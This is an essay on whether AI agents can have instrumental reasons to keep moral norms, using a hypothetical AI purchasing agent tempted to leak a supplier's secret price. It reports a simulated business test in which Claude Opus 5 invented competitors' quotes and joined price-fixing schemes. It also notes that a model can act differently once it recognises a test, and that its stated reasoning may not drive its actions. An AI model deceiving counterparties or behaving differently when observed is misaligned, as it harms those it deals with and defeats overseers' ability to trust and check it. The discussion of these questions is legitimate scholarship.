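# Whether artificial agents can have instrumental reasons to respect moral norms

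## What the question asks

People often have reasons to behave morally that do not come from morality. A shopkeeper, for example, has a reason not to cheat customers because honesty keeps them coming back. Philosophers call these reasons instrumental, meaning that they are reasons to do something because it helps achieve an end. An artificial agent is a constructed system that pursues goals and chooses actions by their expected results. As companies let such systems deal with people on their behalf, it matters in practice whether the systems can also have instrumental reasons to keep moral norms, and how far those reasons extend. Philosophers also dispute whether such reasons are of the right kind, since many hold that moral norms bind an agent whatever its ends.

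Suppose an AI agent negotiates purchases for a manufacturing firm. Its end is to get the firm the pumps it needs at the lowest cost. The firm buys 1,000 pumps a year from each of two suppliers, because neither can make 2,000. The first supplier's list price is $1,000 a pump, but it will sell at $900 if the agent keeps that price secret, and the agent promises to. A week later the agent bargains with the second supplier, which is asking $950 but would come down to $900 if it saw what its rival charges. Leaking the price would save the firm $50,000 a year. But if the first supplier found out, it would return to its list price, which would cost the firm $100,000 a year.

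Agents of roughly this sort already exist. Amazon now offers business customers AI agents that can find software, review the contract terms and make the purchase, as Shao reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026). The customer sets the budget and decides which purchases go to a person for approval. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between language models, and 98.9% ended in agreement.

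The temptation is also realistic. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulated business run by the company Andon Labs, in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes while negotiating with suppliers. It also proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices, and then broke 11 truces. The invented quotes are better evidence than the broken truces because they plainly deceived the suppliers. It is hard to say that breaking a truce between price-fixers wrongs anybody, since nobody should have made the agreement.

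### Reasons, goods and norms

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent acts on it. For example, Sylvan and Chang write in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Practical Reason* that the inflamed tissue in a tooth is a reason to have a root canal. If the purchasing agent can have reasons, the risk to the discount counts in favour of keeping quiet, and the $50,000 counts in favour of leaking. Each is only a *pro tanto* ("to that extent") reason, and what the agent ought to do overall depends on how the reasons on both sides compare. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) applies this notion in a proposed design for ethical AI, in which normative reasons are facts that favour courses of action and a stronger reason can override a weaker one without deleting it.

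A *motivating reason* is the consideration an agent actually acts on. Even when an agent does the right thing, this can differ from the good reason for doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but the minister is corrupt and does so because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

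Motivating and normative reasons can also differ because of error or ignorance. In Parfit's *Reasons and motivation* (1997), someone jumps into a canal because of a false belief, and so has a motivating reason to jump but no normative reason. If the jumper failed to notice that the canal was frozen, there was also a normative reason not to jump, which did not motivate the jumper. The purchasing agent could make both mistakes. It might keep the price secret because it wrongly believes that the second supplier forwards every message to the first. Or it might leak the price because it doesn't know that the two suppliers' sales managers are married to each other.

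Something can explain an action without being a reason of either kind. If the agent writes an email leaking the price and the mail server fails, the failure explains why the price stayed secret. But the failure did not count in favour of secrecy, and the agent did not act on it.

An instrumental reason comes from an agent's ends, and it can fall on either side of these distinctions. The agent has an instrumental reason to keep the secret because secrecy protects the discount, which serves its end of buying cheaply. That reason is normative if the discount really is at risk, and it is also motivating if the agent keeps quiet because of it. The agent's reason to leak is instrumental too, so having an end does not by itself ensure that an agent's reasons favor acting morally.

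The agent seeks a *nonmoral good*, which is something worth having that one can describe without moral terms. Examples include saved money, a reliable supply of pumps, accurate knowledge of the market and a finished task. A *moral norm* is a rule about how to treat others, such as the rule against deceiving them or breaking promises to them.

Some moral norms are also *moral constraints*, which forbid an act even when it would bring about more good. Suppose that the firm is a hospital supplier and would spend the $50,000 on equipment that saves lives, while the leak would do the first supplier only slight harm. If only total good mattered, the agent should leak, but if promise-keeping is a constraint, the promise still forbids it. (Few people think promises hold against every possible gain, so a realistic constraint would give way above some threshold.) Constraints are hard to describe in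 terms of weighing reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an old idea that certain moral reasons "silence" competing reasons instead of outweighing them, so the agent would not weigh the saving at all. An instrumental reason seems unable to do this, because it is only as strong as its contribution to the end. Any argument from nonmoral goods to moral constraints has to overcome that difference.

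The interesting case is an agent that wants cheap pumps and has no moral ends. If the firm wrote "keep your promises" into the agent's ends, the agent would have a reason to keep this promise, but the reason would not be instrumental, because it would not depend on the promise serving some other end.

### Three questions

The sentence "the agent has a reason to keep its promise" can answer any of three questions, which is probably why people run them together:

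- Can such a system have reasons at all, or do people merely find it convenient to talk about it in that way?
- If it can, do its ends give it reason to keep the promise?
- If they do, is that enough for *respecting* the norm, or only for *conforming* to it?

An agent respects a norm, in the sense meant here, when it treats the norm as binding. This means it takes the norm itself as a reason to comply, and not only the consequences of complying. Conforming to a norm only requires doing what it prescribes, for whatever reason.

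Suppose the agent can have reasons. Philosophers have defended similar claims. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, list recent arguments that AI systems may have beliefs and desires, or may respond to moral reasons, and note an equally broad range of critical replies. But even if all those arguments succeeded, they would not settle what this agent has reason to do about this promise. If the first supplier has a 30% chance of finding out, then over one year the expected cost of the leak is 0.3 × $100,000, or $30,000, and the gain is $50,000. The agent's end therefore gives it some reason to keep quiet but a stronger reason to leak.

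This worry applies generally to reasons that depend on what an agent wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that doing what morality requires may serve none of a person's desires, so an account that derives all reasons from desires has trouble showing that everyone has reason to be moral. The pumps case is milder in one respect, because the agent always has some reason to keep quiet as long as discovery is possible. But that reason may be weak, and the supplier will want to know whether it outweighs the agent's reasons to disclose.

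If the chance of discovery rises to 80%, the expected cost of leaking is $80,000, which is more than the gain, so the agent's end favours keeping the promise. Does the agent then respect the norm? It has the same end and calculates in the same way as when it would have leaked at 30%, and the fact that it promised is not part of the calculation.

The encyclopedia takes a parallel human case from the philosopher Julia Markovits. Someone runs into a burning house to save a trapped child, but does it for praise and a reward. The rescuer does the right thing, and the child is just as safe. Yet the rescuer has not responded to the value of the child's life, and on a common view deserves no moral credit.

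A supplier that only wants this week's secret kept doesn't need to know whether a machine deserves moral credit for keeping it. But an agent's motives also affect what it will do next week. The political philosopher John Rawls contrasted citizens who act from principles of justice with citizens who comply while it suits them and are ready to defect when circumstances change. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that, for Rawls's purposes, the problem with strategic compliance is that it is fragile, not that it lacks warm feeling. If they are right, a supplier has a practical interest in knowing which kind of agent it is dealing with.

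Good conduct does not show that an agent has reasons for it either. If the firm installed a filter that deleted the secret price from every outgoing message, the promise would hold every time, but this would be no evidence that the agent can have reasons, let alone that it takes promises seriously. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the same point about prohibitions: if an external mechanism blocks a system from a forbidden act, that does not show that the system recognises the prohibition. Conversely, an agent could respect a norm without having an instrumental reason to. A developer might train it to treat promises as binding even where keeping them serves nothing else it pursues. The open issue would then be whether the agent was making a mistake.

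### "Why be moral?", asked of a machine

A version of this question has long been asked about people. Morris and Singpurwalla explain in *Ring of Gyges* (2013) that in Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon challenges Socrates to show that people have reason to be just and not merely to appear so, since most of them put up with justice for its benefits, as they do with medicine. Philosophers now discuss this challenge as the question "why be moral?" Its best-known illustration is Glaucon's story of a shepherd whose ring makes him invisible, so he can kill a king and take the throne without risk of being caught.

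If no supplier could ever trace a leak, the purchasing agent would be in the shepherd's position. But three features of artificial agents change the problem.

Other people set an artificial agent's ends. Glaucon's argument relies on the claim that people are by nature acquisitive and competitive and find happiness in wealth and power. One reply, which Morris and Singpurwalla illustrate with the work of the philosopher David Gauthier, is that people are also social and need goods that only cooperation provides. We cannot assume that either claim is true of the purchasing agent. Its ends depend on how its developer trained it and what the firm told it to do, and they may differ from the firm's own. Liang and Xu distinguish the real cost of delay to a firm from the patience that the firm's prompt gives its negotiating agent. Of the factors they varied, the prompted patience had the largest effect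 on how the two sides divided the gains. Similarly, a firm that hopes to deal with a supplier for twenty years might instruct its agent to cut this quarter's costs. The agent would then have only a weak reason to keep the promise, even though the firm has a strong one.

However, the ends that others set for an agent need not stay fixed. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that building highly capable agents that cannot question their goals on grounds such as harm or bias is more dangerous than building agents that can. Railton also points out that people have long dealt with corporations and governments, which make contracts and hold themselves to norms even though they lack feelings and a unified consciousness. The purchasing agent is therefore a less strange partner than it first looks.

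People can also copy and alter artificial agents. The shepherd is one man with one reputation to lose, but the firm might run forty copies of its agent on a shared memory, so that one copy makes the promise and another, which promised nothing, discloses the price. The firm might restore the agent from a backup that predates the promise. It might also change the agent's end overnight, removing any reason that depended on the old one. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suspect that such possibilities cast doubt on the usual case for cooperation, which assumes vulnerable, roughly equal individuals who persist through time. The effect need not always be bad for the supplier, though. If all forty copies trade under one name, a single leak can damage the bargaining position of all of them.

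Finally, people can test and inspect artificial agents in ways they cannot test and inspect each other. In the passage that the University of Notre Dame's *Why Be Good?* reproduces, Glaucon asks Socrates to imagine a just man with a lifelong reputation for injustice, because otherwise no one could tell whether he is just for the sake of justice or for the rewards. With a human being this can only be a thought experiment, but engineers can come close to carrying it out on the purchasing agent. They can run the negotiation a thousand times, varying only the chance of discovery, and see whether the agent still keeps the secret when that chance is zero.

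They can also examine the agent's internal workings, since an agent's own account of its motives may be wrong. Sylvan and Chang describe a person who congratulates a nemesis and believes the motive was decency, but hears from a therapist that it was a desire to be liked. Language models have a similar problem, since the reasoning that a model writes out does not always cause the action it selects. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite research that intervenes on a model's internal activations to find out which premises drive its conclusion, though they describe this science as still in its infancy. They also acknowledge that a sophisticated system may recognise a behavioural test and act differently during it. The test would then show only how the agent behaves when it believes that someone is watching.

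## Whether an artificial agent can have reasons of its own

The calculations about the leak assumed that $50,000 a year can give a piece of software a reason to act. The money plainly gives the firm a reason, but whether it also gives the agent one depends on what a normative reason is. The main accounts differ considerably on what an agent must be like to have one.

### Reasons from desires

The best-known desire-based account is Bernard Williams's theory of internal reasons. In the basic form that Robertson takes from Williams's 1981 work, a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of their motives. Williams refined this by requiring that the person be able to reach the action by sound reasoning from motives they already have. His example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. The man is motivated to mix the petrol with tonic,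 but he has no reason to, because he would not choose to do so once he had corrected his mistake.

The purchasing agent doesn't have to want cheap pumps to have motives in Williams's sense. Robertson points out that Williams used the word for aims, ends and evaluative commitments as well as desires. The agent needs a state that moves it to act and that reasoning can start from. If its goal qualifies, it has a reason to leak the price and a reason to keep quiet, as we assumed in the earlier calculations. But the promise itself gives it no reason. If no sound deliberation leads from its goal to keeping promises that nobody can check, Williams would let the supplier call the agent selfish or inconsiderate, but not say that it has a reason it is ignoring.

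Readers disagree about what sort of claim Williams was making about reasons. Queloz notes in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* that many, including T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit, take Williams to be telling people which reasons they have. On the rival reading, Williams was explaining what makes it true that an agent has a reason. A developer who adopted the common reading could work out an artificial agent's reasons from a list of its goals, while one who adopted the rival reading would first have to ask whether a goal that came from training can be a source of reasons at all.

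Mark Schroeder's account is more precise. A fact R is a reason for an agent X to do A when X desires some outcome p, and R helps explain why X's doing A would promote p. Suppose R is the fact that the second supplier would drop to $900 if it saw its rival's price, A is leaking that price, and p is the firm's getting its pumps cheaply. R explains why leaking would promote p, so if the agent desires p, it has a reason to leak. Schroeder characterises a desire by its effects, which are to draw the agent's attention to facts that bear on p and prompt the agent to act on them. An agent that picks the three messages about prices out of 400 emails and acts on them seems to fit this description, which doesn't mention feelings.

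Schroeder also argues that some actions promote almost any desire one could have, which would give everybody certain moral reasons. The purchasing agent is a hard case for this argument. A person has thousands of desires, so keeping a promise has a fair chance of promoting at least one of them. The agent may have only one desire, and it is hard to see how keeping the promise would promote it when nobody could trace a leak.

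### Reasons from values

Value-based accounts start from what is worth doing, whether or not the agent wants to do it. For Joseph Raz, a reason for an action is a fact that makes the action good in some respect. Scanlon treats the idea of a reason as basic and says only that a reason counts in favour of something, a formula that Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, calls widely accepted. Parfit argued that reasons come from the features of what we might want, not from our wanting it. He imagined someone who, even after careful thought, doesn't care about avoiding future agony. A desire-based account may have to say that this person has no reason to avoid the agony, and Parfit found that impossible to believe.

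These accounts reverse the verdicts on the purchasing agent. Its goal alone now gives it little reason to act. Saving the $50,000 is a reason to leak if the firm would spend the money on equipment that saves lives, but not if the firm would spend it on something worthless, however strongly training has disposed the agent to save money. The promise, however, can give the agent a reason to keep it, even though keeping promises serves none of the agent's goals.

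An agent can also have reasons even if nothing is good or bad for it. The harm that a leak would do to the first supplier counts against leaking whether or not the agent has any welfare of its own. Only an egoist theory, on which all of an agent's reasons come from its own welfare, would deny this.

Value-based accounts need some limit on who has reasons. It would be good if a falling rock missed the hiker below, but the rock has no reason to miss. Raz held that a reason must be something the agent could follow, so that the reason could explain the action. Scanlon speaks of creatures that can judge what counts in favour of what and change their attitudes accordingly. An agent that finds a promise in its correspondence and changes its plan because of it has at least the beginnings of this ability, unlike a filter that deletes every message containing the number 900.

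### Reasons from reflection

Kantian accounts, such as Christine Korsgaard's, centre on people's ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. For Korsgaard, the impulse gives them a reason only if they can endorse acting on it. Following Kant, she thinks this means acting on a principle that could hold as a law. For example, a cat that wants a fish just goes after it, but a person can ask whether wanting the fish is a good enough reason to take it from somebody else's plate.

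So for Kantians, the purchasing agent needs more than a goal to have reasons. It must also be able to represent its own principle, perhaps "leak whenever the expected saving exceeds the expected cost", and to reject it. Kantians hold that morality applies to any agent that can do this, whatever its goal. If the purchasing agent can't, it has no reasons in their sense, and even the risk to its discount is only a cause of its behavior.

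A language model can write down such a principle and object to it. The philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu thinks this falls short of moral agency. According to the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, Sanwoolu argues that AI doesn't now have practical judgment, but that the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, has a functional equivalent. That equivalent can form maxims (Kant's word for the principles people act on) that take account of morally important facts. A Kantian who accepts this has to explain what practical judgment does that its functional equivalent doesn't.

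### Reasons as premises of good reasoning

Jonathan Way and others have defended newer accounts that define reasons in terms of reasoning. On these accounts, a fact is a reason for you to do something when good reasoning could take you from that fact, perhaps together with other attitudes you hold, to doing it. For example, the agent could reason from "a leak would put the discount at risk", together with its aim of buying cheaply, to keeping quiet. Whether it could also reason well from "I promised" to keeping quiet, without relying on that aim, depends on what makes reasoning good, and philosophers who disagree about desires and values will also disagree about that.

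The account also requires the agent to be able to reason. Paul Boghossian thinks that a reasoner has to take the premises to support the conclusion. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) borrow a much less demanding notion from his discussion, which they call deflationary. On this notion, a system reasons if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions when it has certain premises. The purchasing agent easily meets this condition, but so does a pocket calculator, so the notion can't distinguish agents that have reasons from devices that don't.

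Engineers can also write the premises by hand. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* represents reasons as default rules, such as following a patient's explicit wish, and uses a priority order to settle conflicts between them. A version for the pump firm might rank "if you promised secrecy, don't disclose" above "if disclosure would lower a price, disclose". Anyone could then see which premise led to which action. But the engineers decided what counts as a reason, and the agent only applied their decision, much as a new employee applies a compliance manual.

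### Feelings, beliefs and reflection

None of these accounts mentions consciousness, but many philosophers think all of them presuppose it. Semler disagrees, and imagines philosophers helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent but feels nothing. Semler goes through four capacities the robot would need: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

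Semler's case is easiest to make for intentional action, which is most of what an instrumental reason requires. Acting intentionally takes beliefs, desires and intentions. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, even when the belief leads someone to pack a passport. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard needn't feel like anything either. Semler rejects theories that define desire through pleasure, arguing that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire, because a cause is distinct from its effect.

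Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts. The purchasing agent would have to notice that a leak would harm the first supplier, treat the harm as counting against leaking, and be able to change its decision if the facts were different. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent must also feel moved by its reasons. Semler answers that people sometimes decide by following an argument that doesn't move them emotionally, and nobody calls them unresponsive to reasons. That seems right about particular decisions but is less convincing about a being that has never felt anything. Semler admits that the claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

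Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* grades systems on five dimensions instead of sorting them into agents and non-agents. The dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. The purchasing agent would score high on efficacy if it could sign orders itself and lower if a manager had to approve each one. It would score low on autonomy if it did nothing until somebody prompted it.

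The agent is goal-directed if it chooses actions for their expected results rather than from something like habit. Psychologists test this in animals by making a reward worthless and watching whether the animal keeps working for it. The firm could run the same test by telling its agent that the firm no longer uses pumps. If the agent keeps haggling over pump prices, perhaps because haggling was rewarded in training, then the value of cheap pumps was not guiding its behavior.

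The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that passing that test can amount to acting for reasons. Some reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, keep a model of which states follow from which actions and how valuable those states are. Butlin says that such a system acts on facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals. Dung thinks this standard is too weak, because the brain also runs calculations about muscle movements that nobody can reflect on, and those aren't a person's reasons. Dung would also require that the system have beliefs it revises in the light of evidence, and that it be able to represent its reasons as reasons and approve or reject them.

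Dung offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. They probably aren't, since a three-year-old who drags a chair to the cupboard to reach the biscuits does it for a reason, although she can't yet ask whether it is a good one. Reflection matters more when the reason is supposed to be moral, or when someone wants to hold the agent responsible. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* criticizes today's machines at this more demanding level, describing them as intelligent and goal-directed but not clearly competent enough to govern themselves as full participants in normative practices.

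*Against Coercion* (2026) is more generous, arguing that weak responsiveness to reasons is enough. Language models arguably show some already, it argues, since they can't deal with demanding users without tracking what those users want. It suggests that a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could also respond to its own. But the system may not have any, because it would need an end that is in some sense its own. A satnav responds to a driver's reasons for getting to the airport without having any reason to be there itself.

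### Whose ends they are

The firm gave the purchasing agent its goal, but it may not follow that the goal is still the firm's, or that the agent has no more reason to pursue it than a calculator has to add numbers.

But people also get many of their ends from others. Suppose a couple who own a pump factory raise their daughter from the age of four to take it over, and at thirty she runs it and badly wants it to thrive. Her parents set out to give her this end, yet she surely has a reason to read the accounts. Mähringer argues more generally in *The Collective Archives of Mind* that the considerations people can endorse as reasons come historically from communities, and that reasoning from these considerations can still be self-determined.

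Unlike a designer, the parents had to work with the temperament their daughter was born with, and she could have gone to sea instead. She can still look at her life, decide that pumps aren't worth it, and sell. But if this is what makes the end hers, the objection is now about whether an agent can examine its end and give it up, rather than where the end came from. A designer could in principle build an agent that can do this.

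The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a harder case. A dean wants a lecturer to publish more, so he hires brainwashers who give her, overnight, the values of her most industrious colleague. She wakes up devoted to her work and endorses the devotion, but many people feel that it isn't really hers. The firm does something similar when it rewrites its agent's goal over a weekend. Mele's case suggests that someone's history affects whether they are autonomous, and perhaps whether the lecturer deserves credit for her articles. But it doesn't show that she lacks reasons. On a desire-based account, she has a reason to go to the library if she wants to finish a paper and the library has the book she needs.

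Corporations are closer to the purchasing agent, because their founders write down what they are for and their shareholders can change it. Yet a company that makes pumps has reason to buy steel, at least if companies have reasons. (Some philosophers think that talk of a company's reasons is only shorthand for its members' reasons.) Semler notes that the comparison is limited because a corporation, though not conscious itself, has conscious members, and someone who thinks reasons require consciousness can say that the corporation relies on theirs. Corporations are therefore better evidence that an agent can have reasons when others set its purpose than that it can have them without being conscious.

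Dung thinks a system is highly autonomous only if it learns enough to develop behavior and goals that its designer didn't intend, because otherwise the designer is still largely in control. But Dung also thinks an account of agency should be neutral between evolution, design and other origins. A goal set by its designer can therefore make the purchasing agent less autonomous without stopping it from being an agent. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar go further. They think a system that can't feel could still be a person in Rawls's political sense if it had a capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They believe current systems lack both capacities, and expect them to appear only if engineers deliberately build them in. This suggests they think a system's ends can be its own even if it was designed to have them.

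Attributing the goal to the agent is also useful in practice, because the agent's goal can diverge from the firm's. If the agent antagonises a supplier that the firm hoped to keep for twenty years, its behaviour has to be explained by the goal it was pursuing rather than by the firm's goals.

### Graff and the explainers

Joris Graff's doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, defended at Utrecht University in March 2026, is much less favorable to the idea that machines can have reasons. Graff asks whether AI systems can have moral reasons and finds that none of the main accounts gives a convincing answer. The purchasing agent suggests one explanation. Philosophers developed these accounts for people, who all have goals, feelings and the ability to reflect, so it rarely mattered which of these gave them reasons. A machine can have some of these without the others.

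Graff's own answer draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a form of life, roughly the shared practices and reactions that give rules and words their meaning. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024), Graff uses this idea to explain how people learn the right lessons from moral examples. For example, a child who gets into trouble for repeating her brother's secret can understand without a separate lesson that her sister's diary is private too. Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* adds that people make moral choices as part of a community in which they learn from each other and hold each other responsible, and that AI systems don't fully belong to it. Graff concludes that neither current AI systems nor any in the foreseeable future have moral reasons.

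"Not fully" allows for partial membership. The purchasing agent learned from a vast amount of human writing, and a supplier who caught it lying could complain, refuse to deal with it and demand new terms. But the agent would not feel ashamed, and the firm would bear the loss. Membership seems to be a matter of degree, and whether such agents qualify could change as people get used to dealing with them, so Graff's forecast is partly about society.

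Graff's conclusion also covers only moral reasons. If Graff is right, the agent has no moral reason to keep its promise, but it may still have another reason, the discount. However, Graff argues separately in the thesis that AI systems don't have motivating reasons either, moral or otherwise, and others directly oppose this claim.

Baum and colleagues want AI systems to explain their recommendations by giving reasons. In their example, a personnel manager called Herbert wants to keep an applicant, April, in the running, but his software leaves her out of its top three. To settle the disagreement sensibly, Herbert has to know whether the software has different facts about April or weighs the same facts differently. Baum and colleagues therefore propose a functional account, on which a system's motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in producing its output, whether or not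 the system is aware of it. On this account, if the purchasing agent leaks when the chance of discovery is 30% but keeps quiet when it is 80%, the chance of discovery is among its motivating reasons.

They accept that even when a system contains no reasoning process, an outsider can construct a good enough explanation by interpreting its behaviour. On 5 March 2026, Eva Schmidt presented a stronger claim from joint work with Kevin Baum and Timo Speith. According to the abstract in Utrecht University's *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, explanations that cite a system's practical reasons can be faithful descriptions of what drives its outputs, not just convenient fictions.

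*The Reasons of AI Systems* (Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well, and suggests how one might argue from this that the systems respond to reasons. A hiring system that makes good recommendations across a wide range of applicants isn't just lucky, so it must be responding to facts that really do favour the people it recommends. This is decent evidence that the system tracks reasons, but weaker evidence that it treats anything as a reason, since a good thermometer also gets the right answer across a wide range of cases without relying on luck.

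Graff (2025) had made a similar objection to the earlier work in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, which divides views of motivating reasons into two families. On causal views, a reason is a state that helps to produce the action, but the agent must also see the consideration as favouring the action. Graff doesn't see how the inner states of an opaque model could amount to seeing it that way. On interpretative views, an explanation must show what made the decision seem good from the decision-maker's own perspective. Someone must be able to answer questions about why it seemed right, and the decision-maker must have recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff thinks that opaque models and the tools for explaining them don't meet these conditions.

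This argument works better against the classifiers that the article discusses than against the purchasing agent. An image classifier that labels a photograph "wolf" because there is snow in it has no recognisable concerns. An agent that has spent a month trying to get pumps for less than $950 appears to have one, and it can answer questions about its choices. Graff would still insist that the answers be accurate, and it is a serious problem here that models often give reasons that didn't cause their actions. But the problem concerns particular explanations, and experimenters can check these by changing the supposed reason and seeing whether the action changes.

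Another way to settle the question would be to look at what the agent can do in conversation. Robert Brandom describes giving and asking for reasons as a game in which making a claim commits the speaker to defending it, and the players keep score of one another's commitments. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues from Brandom's theory that an AI system belongs among reasoners if it can play this game, however complicated its network is.

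Other papers use Brandom to reach the opposite conclusion. *The Testimony Gap* (2025) argues that asserting something is an action that requires moral agency, which machines lack because nobody can hold them responsible. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) objects that people assess the systems' output as part of their scorekeeping, but the systems do no scorekeeping themselves.

It seems that engineers could build an agent that undermines the claim about scorekeeping. The firm could give its agent a ledger of everything the agent has told each supplier, and the agent could consult it, refuse to contradict itself and withdraw claims it can no longer support. Even with the ledger, the supplier could blame only the firm. The supplier therefore has good reason to be careful about taking the agent's word, but this hardly shows that the risk of losing the discount gives the agent no reason to keep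 quiet.

### Whether optimisers can follow norms

The most sweeping recent denial that artificial agents can have reasons of their own is based on how the systems are structured. In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that no system that works entirely by maximising an objective can be governed by norms. The main target is language models trained with human feedback. In this training, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a single score, and developers adjust the first model to score higher.

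Sarma says that a system governed by norms must have some categorical boundaries, which no gain can justify crossing. It must also be able to stop at such a boundary because going on is forbidden, rather than because stopping scores better. Sarma thinks a system that optimizes a single score can meet neither condition. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Similarly, if keeping the promise is worth 100 points to the purchasing agent, it will leak for 101 points of savings, and raising the value of the promise only increases the savings needed to outweigh it.

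Sarma rejects the obvious fixes. Training a model to refuse only adds another weight to the score it optimises, which Sarma thinks is why clever prompts can get around refusals. A filter that blocks forbidden outputs controls the system from outside. Sarma takes designs like GRACE, which keep moral reasoning in a separate module, as confirmation that the optimising part can't reason morally on its own.

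The argument moves too quickly from how developers train a system to how the trained system works. Natural selection, roughly speaking, also favours whatever leaves more descendants, but it produced people who won't betray a friend no matter what they would gain. Sarma would say that more goes on in people than optimisation, but that might also be true of a trained network. After training, an ordinary language model produces text using whatever training left behind, without looking up a score for each answer. Experiments would have to show whether what training left behind includes anything like a categorical boundary.

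An agent can also maximise without treating everything as tradable. Let P be the set of actions that break no promise, and let the agent choose the cheapest action in P. Then no saving, however large, can make it leak the secret price, because leaking is never among the options it compares. Sarma would call P an external rule, and is right that no list of rules can foresee every case. A fixed list of forbidden phrases wouldn't catch an agent that never states the secret price but tells the second supplier that $901 would be "just slightly too high". Recognising that this breaks the promise takes judgment. But an agent could use judgment to work out which actions belong in P and still refuse to break a promise for any saving.

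Sarma's standard also implies that few human promises are governed by norms. It doesn't count a boundary that gives way under enough pressure as a boundary, and most of us would break a promise of secrecy to save a life. Sarma concedes that outside observation could show that a system lacks the required mechanism, but not that it has it, so a supplier couldn't use the test to find a trustworthy agent, human or artificial. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) recommends defining norms through behaviour instead and leaving the mechanism open until researchers have found one.

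Even if Sarma were right, on a desire-based account the purchasing agent would still have a reason to protect its discount. The agent could always trade that reason off against others, since its strength depended on the chance of discovery. But if Sarma's argument held, the agent could not keep the promise for the reason that breaking it is forbidden.

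## What having an end gives an agent reason to do

It seems obvious that the purchasing agent has a reason to protect its discount, but perhaps only because wanting cheap pumps is harmless. Many philosophers deny that adopting an end can by itself create a reason. If they are right, an artificial agent needs more than a goal to have an instrumental reason to keep a promise.

### The instrumental principle

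Philosophers call the rule that links ends to means the *instrumental principle*. They state it in two ways, which differ in how much of the sentence the word "ought" governs. With E for an end and M for a means, the versions are:

- *Narrow scope*: if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, you ought to intend M.
- *Wide scope*: you ought to make it the case that, if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, you intend M.

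Suppose a farmer intends to poison the well his neighbours drink from, and believes he can do it only by buying arsenic. On the narrow version, he ought to intend to buy arsenic. But nothing counted in favour of buying it yesterday, and since then he has only made up his mind. This is the *bootstrapping* problem, for which Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* refers readers to a 1981 article by Michael Bratman. Raz (2005) argues in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that the aim of killing an innocent person is no reason at all to buy poison, so it doesn't help to say that the farmer has a weak reason that better reasons defeat. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, also finds it incredible that people could give themselves a reason to pursue an end just by adopting it.

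The wide version seems to avoid this. Let I(E) mean that the farmer intends to poison the well, B that he believes arsenic is necessary, I(M) that he intends to buy arsenic, and O(X) that X ought to be the case. The narrow version is (I(E) & B) → O(I(M)). The farmer meets the condition, so it follows that he ought to intend to buy arsenic. The wide version is O((I(E) & B) → I(M)), which doesn't imply that conclusion. He can comply with it by intending to buy arsenic, giving up his plan, or ceasing to believe that he needs arsenic.

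The wide principle may be too lenient about how the farmer complies with it. He satisfies it just as well by talking himself into believing that table salt would work as by giving up the plan. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* reports this complaint and a more basic one, that nobody has found a satisfying answer to why one should comply with the principle at all.

An agent may also be unable to change its end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* considers someone who intends to stay in power, believes this requires intending to kill a rival, and cannot change either the intention or the belief. This person can comply with the wide version of the requirement only by intending to kill the rival. Few people are so rigid, but a designer might build a system that cannot revise its goal. If such a system intended to poison the well and could not doubt that it needed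 arsenic, it could comply with the wide version only by intending to get arsenic, as the narrow version requires.

Raz thinks bootstrapping comes back even for agents that can change their minds. Suppose the farmer has a reason to avoid keeping his plan without buying arsenic. Buying arsenic is one way to avoid this, and one has a reason to do whatever conforms to a reason. So he has a reason to buy arsenic as well as a reason to drop the plan, although the wide version was supposed to give him no reason to buy it. Raz accepts that this doesn't mean the farmer *ought* to buy it, since dropping the plan may be the better way to comply.

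A similar argument would give everybody a reason to do everything, so this one needs careful handling. The purchasing agent has a reason to buy pumps. If it thereby had a reason to *either buy pumps or burn down the warehouse*, it would also have a reason to burn down the warehouse, since that is one way of doing what it has reason to do. Raz rejects the first step, denying that a reason to do one thing is automatically a reason to do that thing or something else. A defender of wide scope can object to the second step by arguing that a reason to avoid a bad combination needn't favour each way of avoiding it.

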